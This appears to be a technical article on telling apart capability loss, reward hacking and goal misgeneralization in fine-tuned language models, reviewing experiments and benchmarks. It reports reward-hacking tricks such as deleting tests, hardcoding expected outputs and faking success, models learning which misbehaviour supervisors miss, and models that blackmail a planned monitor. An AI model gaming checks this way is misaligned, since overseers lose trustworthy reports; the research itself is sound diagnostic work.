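# Telling apart capability loss, reward exploitation and changed objectives in fine-tuned models

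## The three failures and why each needs a different repair

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to make a general model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or write better code. Sometimes fine-tuning makes the model worse, at least at some tasks, and the developer has to work out why.

Suppose a developer takes a model that writes decent code and uses reinforcement learning to train it to fix bugs in real software projects. The model attempts a fix, a set of tests scores the repaired program, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores rise over the training run, but on new problems, with tests that weren't used in training, the model does worse than it did before.

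The model may have lost a skill, which is called *capability loss*. Perhaps it was trained only on small code repairs, and getting better at those damaged its ability to design a larger program. Neither careful prompting nor a little retraining restores the skill.

The model may instead have learned to pass tests without fixing bugs. This is *proxy exploitation*, better known as reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, lists some known ways to do it: changing or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer, and making the program exit early and report success. These tricks can earn full marks in training and be useless on new problems, though the model may still be able to fix bugs.

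In *objective shift*, the model works competently towards something the developer did not intend. This can happen even when the training reward was sound. Suppose that in training, code that ran without an error message nearly always worked. The model could learn a settled tendency to make error messages disappear. On a new problem, it would then catch every error, put in a plausible value and carry on. It would do this for ordinary users too, when nothing is scoring the result.

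### Some vocabulary

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer supplies example answers and the model learns to reproduce them piece by piece. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each whole answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, describes two main sources for that score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer. Its predictions are then used as the score. For mathematics and code, the score can instead come from an automatic check of whether the answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. The coding model above was trained with this kind of check.

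The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, whatever supplies it. The *true reward* is the best available measure of what the developer wanted, and the developer keeps it out of training. Lambert uses "over-optimisation" to mean pushing up the proxy until it harms the true objective, after improving it at first. He separates this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on fresh ones by the same measure. An over-optimised model has really become better at what the proxy measures, but the proxy is flawed, so testing the model on fresh problems with the same grader may show nothing wrong.

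To keep the model from drifting too far, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{proxy}} - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The *KL divergence*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log \pi_{\text{new}} - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over answers that the new model produces. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If the reference model gives an answer once in 200 attempts and the new model gives it once in two, each occurrence adds $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, to the sum being averaged. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the new model closer to the reference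 model. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction, so a large value is equally consistent with a lost skill, an exploit or a new objective.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training, which a developer can use to compare the model before and after further training, or to return to the earlier version. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts.

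### When better planning makes things worse

The case for telling the failures apart rests largely on a short argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). The paper considers a model that behaves well in training but badly in a new setting. The model may be incompetent there, or it may competently pursue an unintended high-level goal. The second case is called *goal misgeneralization*, and it is one of the routes to objective shift.

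Imagine an agent that plans its actions using two learned parts. One predicts the probability of each state that could follow a given state and action, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The other estimates how rewarding a state is, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$. (Ngo and colleagues call this second part a reward model, but it is inside the agent and guides its choices, unlike the scorer, also called a reward model, that the developer uses in training.) The agent considers possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

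Better predictions will probably help an agent that blunders because its predictions are poor. But if its estimates of reward are systematically biased, better predictions will make it reach the wrong outcome more reliably. A developer who knows only that the agent does badly may get either result by improving its planning.

An experiment they cite shows what this looks like. An agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up every key made sense. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Training that agent to navigate faster would make it collect useless keys faster. The reward was not at fault, since the designers did want the agent to open boxes.

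The argument depends only on a model's skill and its use of that skill being able to change somewhat independently. It can therefore hold even if language models have no distinct predicting and judging parts that a developer could upgrade separately. Ngo and colleagues offer the planner as an aid to intuition and leave open how far existing networks plan in any such way. Something similar seems to hold for proxy exploitation, where extra skill can go into finding loopholes. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reports a study by Pan and colleagues in which, under badly specified rewards, more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones.

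"Goal" and "objective" describe behaviour here. A model has the objective of silencing errors if its actions tend to silence them across many situations, and if knowing this helps predict what it will do next. This does not assume that the model has desires. Hadshar points out that the examples of goal misgeneralization known in 2023 showed only behaviour, which either a simple heuristic or a learned goal might produce. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter notion, which requires the model to select its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes, but a developer can diagnose an objective shift without knowing whether the model does this. Even the looser sense fits emergent misalignment poorly. Betley and colleagues call it diffuse and not goal-directed, and a model that praises Nazi ideology in one answer and gives illegal advice in the next is not obviously working towards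 any one thing.

### The usual repairs, and what happens when they are swapped

A model that has lost a skill needs practice on the missing tasks, older training data mixed back in, or a new run with a stronger KL penalty so that it loses less. If a model is exploiting its reward, more practice with the same reward strengthens the exploit, because training reinforces anything that earns the score. If the model's objective has shifted, more practice brings back the planner's problem.

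Proxy exploitation calls for changes to the reward or the training environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, which generally need a new rule, from cases where the rule is reasonable but the environment has a loophole, which usually need the loophole closed. It notes that the border between the two is fuzzy. A loophole can arise when a task built from a real software project still contains the project's later history, including the official fix, which a model can look up. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how developers who had noticed a tendency to reward hacking in early experiments closed this loophole by deleting all history after the task's starting point. They also screened their environments for other exploits and found many that had not appeared in training.

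Superficial patches often fail to stop reward exploitation. In the simulated rule systems of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit, but the models complied with the patch's wording and kept using the same mechanism. Exploitation continued unless a patch repaired the reward function itself. Penalties carry a related risk. Ngo and colleagues describe how a model that loses reward whenever its supervisors catch it misbehaving can learn which misbehaviour they miss.

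A stricter reward doesn't help a model that has only lost a skill. There is no loophole to close, and if the model never produces a working program, reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce. The key-collecting agent wouldn't benefit from a stricter reward either, because its reward was already correct. Repairing that agent requires training situations in which the intended objective and the learned one lead to different actions.

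The natural repair for objective shift is to supply such situations. For emergent misalignment, developers also mix benign data into the harmful data, fine-tune afterwards on examples of good behaviour, or use *inoculation prompting*, which presents the bad behaviour as acceptable during training so that it does not become a general habit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that all three can appear to work while the harmful behaviour still occurs when the prompt contains particular cues.

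Alignment training can also do harm when the model has lost a skill, because it isn't designed to restore the skill and may weaken others. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures a broader "alignment tax" the same way, on general tasks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found such a trade-off. A blunt behavioural fix can do damage even when the model is cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a puzzle environment for studying reward hacking, in which strict instructions against tampering suppressed the cheating but also destroyed honest performance.

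A developer could remove any of the three failures by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but this would also remove whatever the model had gained from the training. If the developer then trains it again with the same tasks and reward, it will quite likely fail in the same way.

### Why the three get lumped together

A developer usually first sees a drop in a single score, which any of the three failures could cause. A benchmark's scoring can also conflate them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for single features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. It counted the entire gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking. Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, so they were rated as the worse hackers. The study compared finished models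 with one another and did not look at a model before and after fine-tuning.

That is in tension with Pan and colleagues' finding that capable agents stray further. This may be partly because a model that builds each feature honestly but cannot get the features to work together leaves the same gap as one that exploits the tests. The failures that Zhao and colleagues describe range from features that do not share state to a 2,900-line lookup table presented as a compiler. The lookup table is plainly an exploit, but the unshared state could just be weak engineering. Khalifa and colleagues are more careful about this distinction. They do not consider passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones to be evidence of reward hacking by itself, since ordinary mistakes produce the same result.

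Capability loss can pass for misalignment too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that common tests for emergent misalignment can confuse the two, and their definition explicitly excludes lost capability. A model that has learned the wrong thing can also look as if it lacks capability. Hadshar describes an image classifier that had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of a malignant tumour. On more varied pictures it would merely look inaccurate, even though it had learned the wrong thing thoroughly.

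The failures also cause one another. In some runs by Khalifa and colleagues, models that had been solving the puzzles honestly stopped doing so as they learned to cheat. This decline does not show whether they had lost the skill or were just not using it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) links exploitation to broader misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints in the prompt about how to cheat. Runs that learned to cheat also behaved worse in scenarios far from coding, such as those offering a chance to use blackmail against a planned monitoring system or to frame a colleague. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such increase in misbehaviour. Misalignment also stayed low when the loopholes were closed, so reinforcement learning on code is probably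 not the cause by itself. The hints made cheating easier to learn than it is in most real training, so the experiment shows that misbehaviour can spread this way, but not how often it does. When it does spread, the developer has to repair both the cheating and the broader misbehaviour, and closing the loophole directly addresses only the cheating.

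## Defining the failures so that a test can separate them

A definition helps with diagnosis only if a developer can measure what it describes, and if the measurement comes out differently for different failures. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) made an early distinction between lost competence and a wrong objective by suggesting rating a system on two axes, roughly capability and alignment, instead of one. Mikulik admitted that this was difficult to measure, because anyone can record how far a score falls in a new situation, but there was no obvious way to measure either axis separately.

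Most attempts to fill that gap date from 2021 and 2022. Their definitions remain more useful than their results, which are weak evidence of how current models behave because they came from game-playing agents or language models much weaker than today's.

### Agents and devices

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the most explicit definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose experiments include the key-collecting agent described earlier. An agent first learns to earn a reward $R$, the intended objective, and then something in its environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little of $R$ because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, $R'$.

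"Acting capably" still needs a definition that doesn't mention $R$. Langosco and colleagues get one by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. Perhaps an *agent* produced it, meaning something that pursues a reward. Or perhaps a *device* did, meaning something that follows a fixed rule from observation to action. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

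$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The left side is the agent mixture. For every candidate reward $R$, it weights the probability that something pursuing $R$ would produce this trajectory by $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, the prior plausibility of that reward. The device mixture does the same for every candidate rule $d$. Because the agent mixture covers many rewards, a tester doesn't have to guess in advance which wrong objective the model learned.

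A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces there. We can also use Bayes' rule to rank the objectives $R$ that the policy might be pursuing, since $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau)$ is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, where they knew the right answer because they had generated the trajectories themselves. Each accessible square defined a candidate reward, which gave an agent 1 for reaching that square. Agents could take some random steps. A device could detect only the type of cell in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and responded to each type with a set move, also with some random steps.

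They wrote four kinds of trajectory. In training conditions, the policy takes the shortest path to a goal in a fixed place. The misgeneralizing policy still takes the shortest path to that place after the goal has moved. The policy with a capability failure has memorised one route. When it starts elsewhere, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the route, which it then follows. The robust policy goes straight to the goal wherever the goal is.

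| Trajectory | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If both explanations start out equally likely, the last column is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}} + p_{\text{dev}})$. For the misgeneralizing policy the two logarithms differ by 15.9, so the trajectory is $e^{15.9}$, or about eight million, times likelier under the agent mixture. For the capability failure the difference is 3 in the other direction, which makes the device mixture about 20 times likelier. (The rounded figures give a probability near 0.05. The published 0.0674 presumably comes from unrounded ones.)

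The misgeneralizing and robust policies both get 0.9999, so the comparison of mixtures can't distinguish a good objective from a bad one. Low reward separates the misgeneralizing policy from the robust one, but a policy that has merely broken also gets low reward, so the definition needs both conditions.

Nobody can run this calculation on a large language model. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the sums soon become intractable. The answer also depends on which devices are included in the comparison, since a device that could see its own position might memorise every shortest path. For a fine-tuned model, we can still ask whether the score is low and whether some aim predicts the outputs better than a fixed habit or noise would.

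### The coin, the wall and the right-hand side

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

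"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counts an agent that dies or gets stuck as a capability failure, and one that misses the coin but reaches the end as goal misgeneralization. This test doesn't involve computing any mixtures, so it is cruder than the formal one but much easier to copy.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, and more randomisation helped further. In those levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" required different actions. But 2% may not be enough in other settings. In a maze version of the experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

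"The end of the level" describes the CoinRun agent's objective only vaguely, because moving right and moving to the final wall produce the same behavior in every ordinary level. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. An agent whose objective was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back. The CoinRun agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

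The agent's internal estimates didn't match its behaviour. It had learned both an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to correct the actor. Those estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, while the actor went right. In training, reaching the wall and going right amounted to the same thing as getting the coin, which was what the designers wanted.

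The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That fits the ordinary test levels, but the agent's behavior at the permeable wall is evidence against it. Even "move right" is only the best of the explanations tried so far, since an agent whose objective was to get as far as possible from its starting point would also have walked through the wall.

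Sometimes it is unclear what the designers intended. Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow line and was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but good performance if they wanted it to seek yellow things. A developer has to write down the intended objective before testing for a departure from it.

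Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the coin problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. If an environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that would lead to very bad results elsewhere, and the training method can produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof gives no probability for this outcome, which depends on which goal is easier to learn with the training algorithm.

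Their definition of goal misgeneralization is also stricter than the mixture-based one. It requires the agent to be optimal for the wrong goal in the new situations, while Langosco and colleagues require only that it look more like an agent than a device. Few language models would meet the stricter standard, so it is better suited to proofs than to diagnosis.

### Whether the model could have done better

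The definition based on mixtures is too broad. An agent that skilfully reaches the end of the level but lacks the ability to reach a moved coin would still count as misgeneralizing its goal, though it might just need more practice. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) excludes such cases by requiring that the model could have done the intended task.

One definition of goal misgeneralization relies on two terms. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if tuning gets it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean a better prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other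 goal and not with the intended one. This definition doesn't require a reward, so it also covers models that learned from examples.

In one case from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though it could observe its own rewards. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while following the bad partner scored clearly below zero. Doing worse than chance is therefore a useful hint that a model is competently doing something else, at least on tasks where it can lose points.

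Another case involves Gopher, a language model with no reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. The prompt contained ten worked dialogues in which the computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" After the user replied "6", it answered 8. The model could add, but its behaviour was consistent with a rule of asking at least one question before answering.

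The learned goal can also lie between the right one and a wrong one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world where shields protected it from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of each one. In 200-step episodes, the agent went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it still collected apples. Training had rewarded apples and never shields, so it provided some information to tell the two goals apart, but too little for the agent to learn the right one.

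Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and a developer who uses it has to decide what counts as "quick" and "well". The definition also doesn't distinguish a capability the model has lost from one it never had. The agent with the upside-down view, for example, had never been able to navigate that way, so it hadn't lost anything. A fine-tuned model has lost a capability if the earlier checkpoint passes the quick-tuning test and the new model fails it.

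OpenAI's developers had used a similar idea in 2021 for Codex, a family of language models fine-tuned on public code. They counted a model as misaligned with a user's intent if it gave one output where the user would prefer another, even though it could produce the preferred output and could distinguish situations where the user wants one from those where the user wants the other. Evidence of capability could come from prompting, light fine-tuning, altering the model's internals, or success at another task that requires the same ability.

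The second condition covers a case that the other definitions leave unclear. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes code that hides error messages. It may still be able to write code that reports them, but have become bad at working out from a request which kind the user wants. Losing that skill is also a capability loss.

Codex's developers tested it on prompts containing example code, and it wrote worse code when the examples had subtle bugs than when they were correct. This gap was larger in larger models, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The better code Codex wrote after correct examples showed that it could have produced fewer bugs. The developers did not measure the other condition, whether the model could tell what the user wanted. They inferred that it could because they assumed that a little fine-tuning would easily teach it to recognise the instruction.

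They also raised the possibility that buggy examples were unfamiliar enough to throw the model off, in which case it wouldn't really be capable of writing good code in that setting. They thought this unlikely, because public code is full of mistakes and they had chosen common ones, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, in code that often still ran. That argument seems fair, but it relies on the training data rather than a test of the model. They could have checked directly by briefly fine-tuning the model on correct code following buggy examples and measuring how much training it took to close the gap. The same worry applies whenever a developer tests a fine-tuned model on odd prompts.

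### Where proxy exploitation differs

A model that misgeneralizes its goal may have earned its training reward without exploiting it. The CoinRun agent got the coin in every level it completed during training, but scored poorly on the same reward function once the coin was moved. Langosco and colleagues use that score to separate goal misgeneralization from reward exploitation. A model that exploits a badly specified reward behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly on that reward, while a model that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly on it in the new setting.

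A developer can therefore check for exploitation by scoring the new outputs with both the old training grader and a better measure. If the grader's score is still high and the better measure's is low, that points to exploitation. If both are low, a lost skill or a shifted objective is more likely. During training, the true reward can separate exploitation from objective shift because it is already low for the exploiting model, whereas the proxy reward can be high for both.

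The developer has to do this while the loophole is open. If a program only returns stored answers to the old tests, rescoring it with new tests would make the exploit look like one of the other failures.

Friedl and colleagues have two theorems, one for each side of this distinction. They consider an evaluator who rewards the answers it believes to be true, and an agent they call an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is optimal for the reward becomes an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an evaluation simulator or an honest agent. Both cases can lead to the same behaviour on code that is too subtle for the evaluator to judge. Correcting the training labels would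 help only in the first case, because in the second the labels were already right.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps nearly all its training questions were harmless and it learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But its developers had told raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. If the raters would have preferred the harmful answer, the reward was at fault. One of the developers guessed that raters had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The model's answer fits both explanations, so only the training ratings could settle it.

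### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All these definitions separate what a model pursues from how well it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine how to separate the two. They wrote about humans, but the proof applies to any fixed policy.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives an action for each state, so $p(R) = \pi$. The planner accounts for all of the agent's competence, bias and clumsiness. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

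A model with only one decision to make illustrates the problem. Its program has failed, and it can either report the error or hide it, but it always hides it.

| Planner | Reward for hiding | Reward for reporting | Action | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Hides | It competently pursues hiding |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Hides | It prefers reporting and always gets it wrong |
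| Ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | Hides | It has a fixed habit and no objective |

Watching the model for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume perfect knowledge of what it does in every state. This is a deeper problem than the one in CoinRun, where each new kind of level ruled out some objectives, but only if we assume the agent was good at pursuing its objective.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are close to the minimum length. Flipping the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length, so for any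 sensible account of what someone wants, there is another, about equally simple, on which they want the opposite and always fail. The account that people would accept is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which mistakes someone makes and how badly. The argument for this last claim is informal, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

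A system's beliefs are a further unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even if a system is competent and its goal is known, its past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new setting. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects patients. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models agree on all the data so far but differ on these patients. One predicts average results of 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second, while the other predicts 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. A surprising choice of treatment might therefore reflect an unexpected belief about the drug rather than a changed goal.

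### What prompting and retraining add

In the discussion below *2-D Robustness*, one commenter asked why keep two axes if policies have no unique split. Another replied that Armstrong and Mindermann rule out a unique split only for someone who makes no further assumptions. In practice people have other information, and experiments with prompts or fine-tuning can often show whether a failure comes from a lack of capability.

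That reply seems right, but it also relies on assumptions. Prompting and retraining provide different kinds of evidence, too. A prompt is part of what a model observes, so the model's responses to every possible prompt are already part of the policy that Armstrong and Mindermann take as known. Retraining changes the policy, and how easily it changes depends on what the network has stored, which a list of outputs doesn't include.

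When a developer asks the model that hides errors to let them through, it does so at once. The natural conclusion is that it had the skill all along and was using it for something else. The other explanation is that the model was always trying to report errors and failing, which can be true only if it gained the skill the moment the prompt changed. No output can refute that. Developers reject it because they assume that an instruction changes how a model uses its skills without changing the skills themselves, which is reasonable but not something they have observed.

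Retraining as a test assumes that a small amount of training uncovers a skill rather than teaching it. A developer can partly check this by giving the same training to a comparable model that never had the skill. If that model learns just as fast, the quick recovery is weak evidence that the skill was still there. Failure to bring out a skill is harder to interpret than success, since a weak prompt, too little training or a model that holds back would all look like a missing skill.

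Another way to get the extra information is to study cases where the objective is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a system on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them, and the system learns to infer rewards even from very poor attempts. It doesn't need a theory of how the behaviour arises, but the kind of behaviour has to stay the same between training and use. A developer could likewise compare a suspect model with reference models built to have known faults, but this would assume that the suspect model goes wrong in the same way. An earlier paper, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), tried to learn the planner. This could work better than assuming the wrong planner, but the losses from the approximations it needed outweighed this gain.

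### What each failure predicts

Under those assumptions, we expect different results from each of the three failures. The table describes each failure occurring alone, in a model whose earlier checkpoint had the relevant skill. Real models can show a mixture of failures, and emergent misalignment doesn't fit neatly into any column. The error patterns are tendencies, because a model that has lost one specific skill can also fail in a very regular way.

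| | Capability loss | Proxy exploitation | Objective shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Low on tasks that need the lost skill; may still rise on training tasks that don't | High wherever the loophole is open | Can be high in training; low in new situations where the learned and intended objectives part |
| True reward | Low on tasks that need the lost skill | Low even on the training tasks where the model uses the exploit | Can be high in training; low where the objectives part |
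| Elicited skill | Below the earlier checkpoint, even after prompting and light retraining | Usually close to the earlier checkpoint | Close to the earlier checkpoint |
| Error pattern | Varied mistakes, with more on harder tasks | Mistakes gather where the grader doesn't look | Mistakes keep leading to the same kind of outcome |
| Behaviour once the exploit is closed | No real change | Proxy reward drops at once; with retraining, the model returns to honest work or finds another loophole | Little change; the tendency persists |
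| Behaviour on unrelated tasks | Normal unless they need the lost skill | Often normal, though learned cheating can spread into wider misbehaviour | The same tendency appears wherever a task gives it an opening |

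## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Most rows of that table describe a change, so a developer has to run the same tests at least twice, before and after training, and compare the scores. Chance variation in a single training run, the length of the training answers or the settings of an automatic grader can each produce a difference that looks like one of the three failures.

The studies in this section used supervised fine-tuning, where a researcher can easily swap one set of answers for another. Most of their methods also work for reinforcement learning, though the controls need some adjustment.

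### Which models to compare

The baseline should be the checkpoint where the suspect training started. A coding model may have gone through general instruction tuning, then supervised training on example bug fixes, then reinforcement learning. Comparing the finished model with the original would mix the effects of all three stages.

A single fine-tuning run is also a poor guide to what the training does. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary questions and answers with no safety content. They repeated each run five times, changing only the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. The largest difference between seeds was in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which fulfilled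 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Some of that gap came from randomness in the answers, since one model's scores also varied across repeated tests. Every fine-tuned model did clearly worse than its starting point, so the seed affected only how much worse it did. Seed variation is more likely to mislead when a developer compares two fine-tuned models, such as one with a repair and one without, because a nine-point improvement could come entirely from the seed.

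Seeds probably matter even more in reinforcement learning, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the model happens to produce it. Two runs with different seeds but otherwise identical settings could end with one model that exploits the reward and one that doesn't.

Testing checkpoints saved during fine-tuning also helps. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and rarer later, so a single measurement could have made the models look more or less safe depending on when it was taken. In reinforcement learning, saved checkpoints also let a developer see whether a skill faded gradually or disappeared just as the proxy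 reward jumped.

### Matched controls

To find out which part of the training caused a measured change, a developer needs a *matched control*, which is another copy of the starting checkpoint fine-tuned on the same prompts with the same settings, but with harmless or correct answers. If both copies get worse by the same amount, the content of the suspect answers probably isn't the cause.

The training sets being compared have to match closely. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe answers to the same financial questions. The risky answers made it misaligned, as in earlier studies. Training on 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse the misalignment, and another round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched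 the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

As a different control, Fraser and colleagues had the small Llama model answer the training questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It went through the same procedure as the other models but fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests afterwards. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from something new in the original answers, either their content or their format, rather than from the fine-tuning procedure itself.

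In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so a developer can't create a control by swapping the answers in the training data. The nearest equivalent is a second run on the same tasks with the loophole closed. Jose and Stastny used such a run to show that training on code was probably not enough to cause misbehaviour. A developer can run this control only after finding the loophole. Until then, supervised training on correct solutions to the same tasks could serve as a rougher control, but it changes the training method as well as the content.

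### How EMERGE measures a shift

The most complete worked design is EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues' benchmark for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned 8 openly available models on each of 13 datasets that can cause it, such as incorrect legal advice and insecure code, to produce 104 fine-tuned models. All but one dataset had a matched control with the same prompts.

EMERGE has 3,202 test prompts for eight behaviours: hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, discrimination, dangerous content, abusive content, hostility to human oversight, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Scoring each behaviour separately can reveal changes that other tests miss. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight open-ended questions that most earlier studies had used, but clearly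 increased discrimination.

A model trained to give bad medical advice will give more of it, which shows only that it learned its task. So Domingues and colleagues labelled each test prompt by subject and removed any whose subject appeared even once in the training data. For the model trained on incorrect science, this left only 49 of the 400 weapons prompts, too few to meet their minimum of 100 for considering a behaviour.

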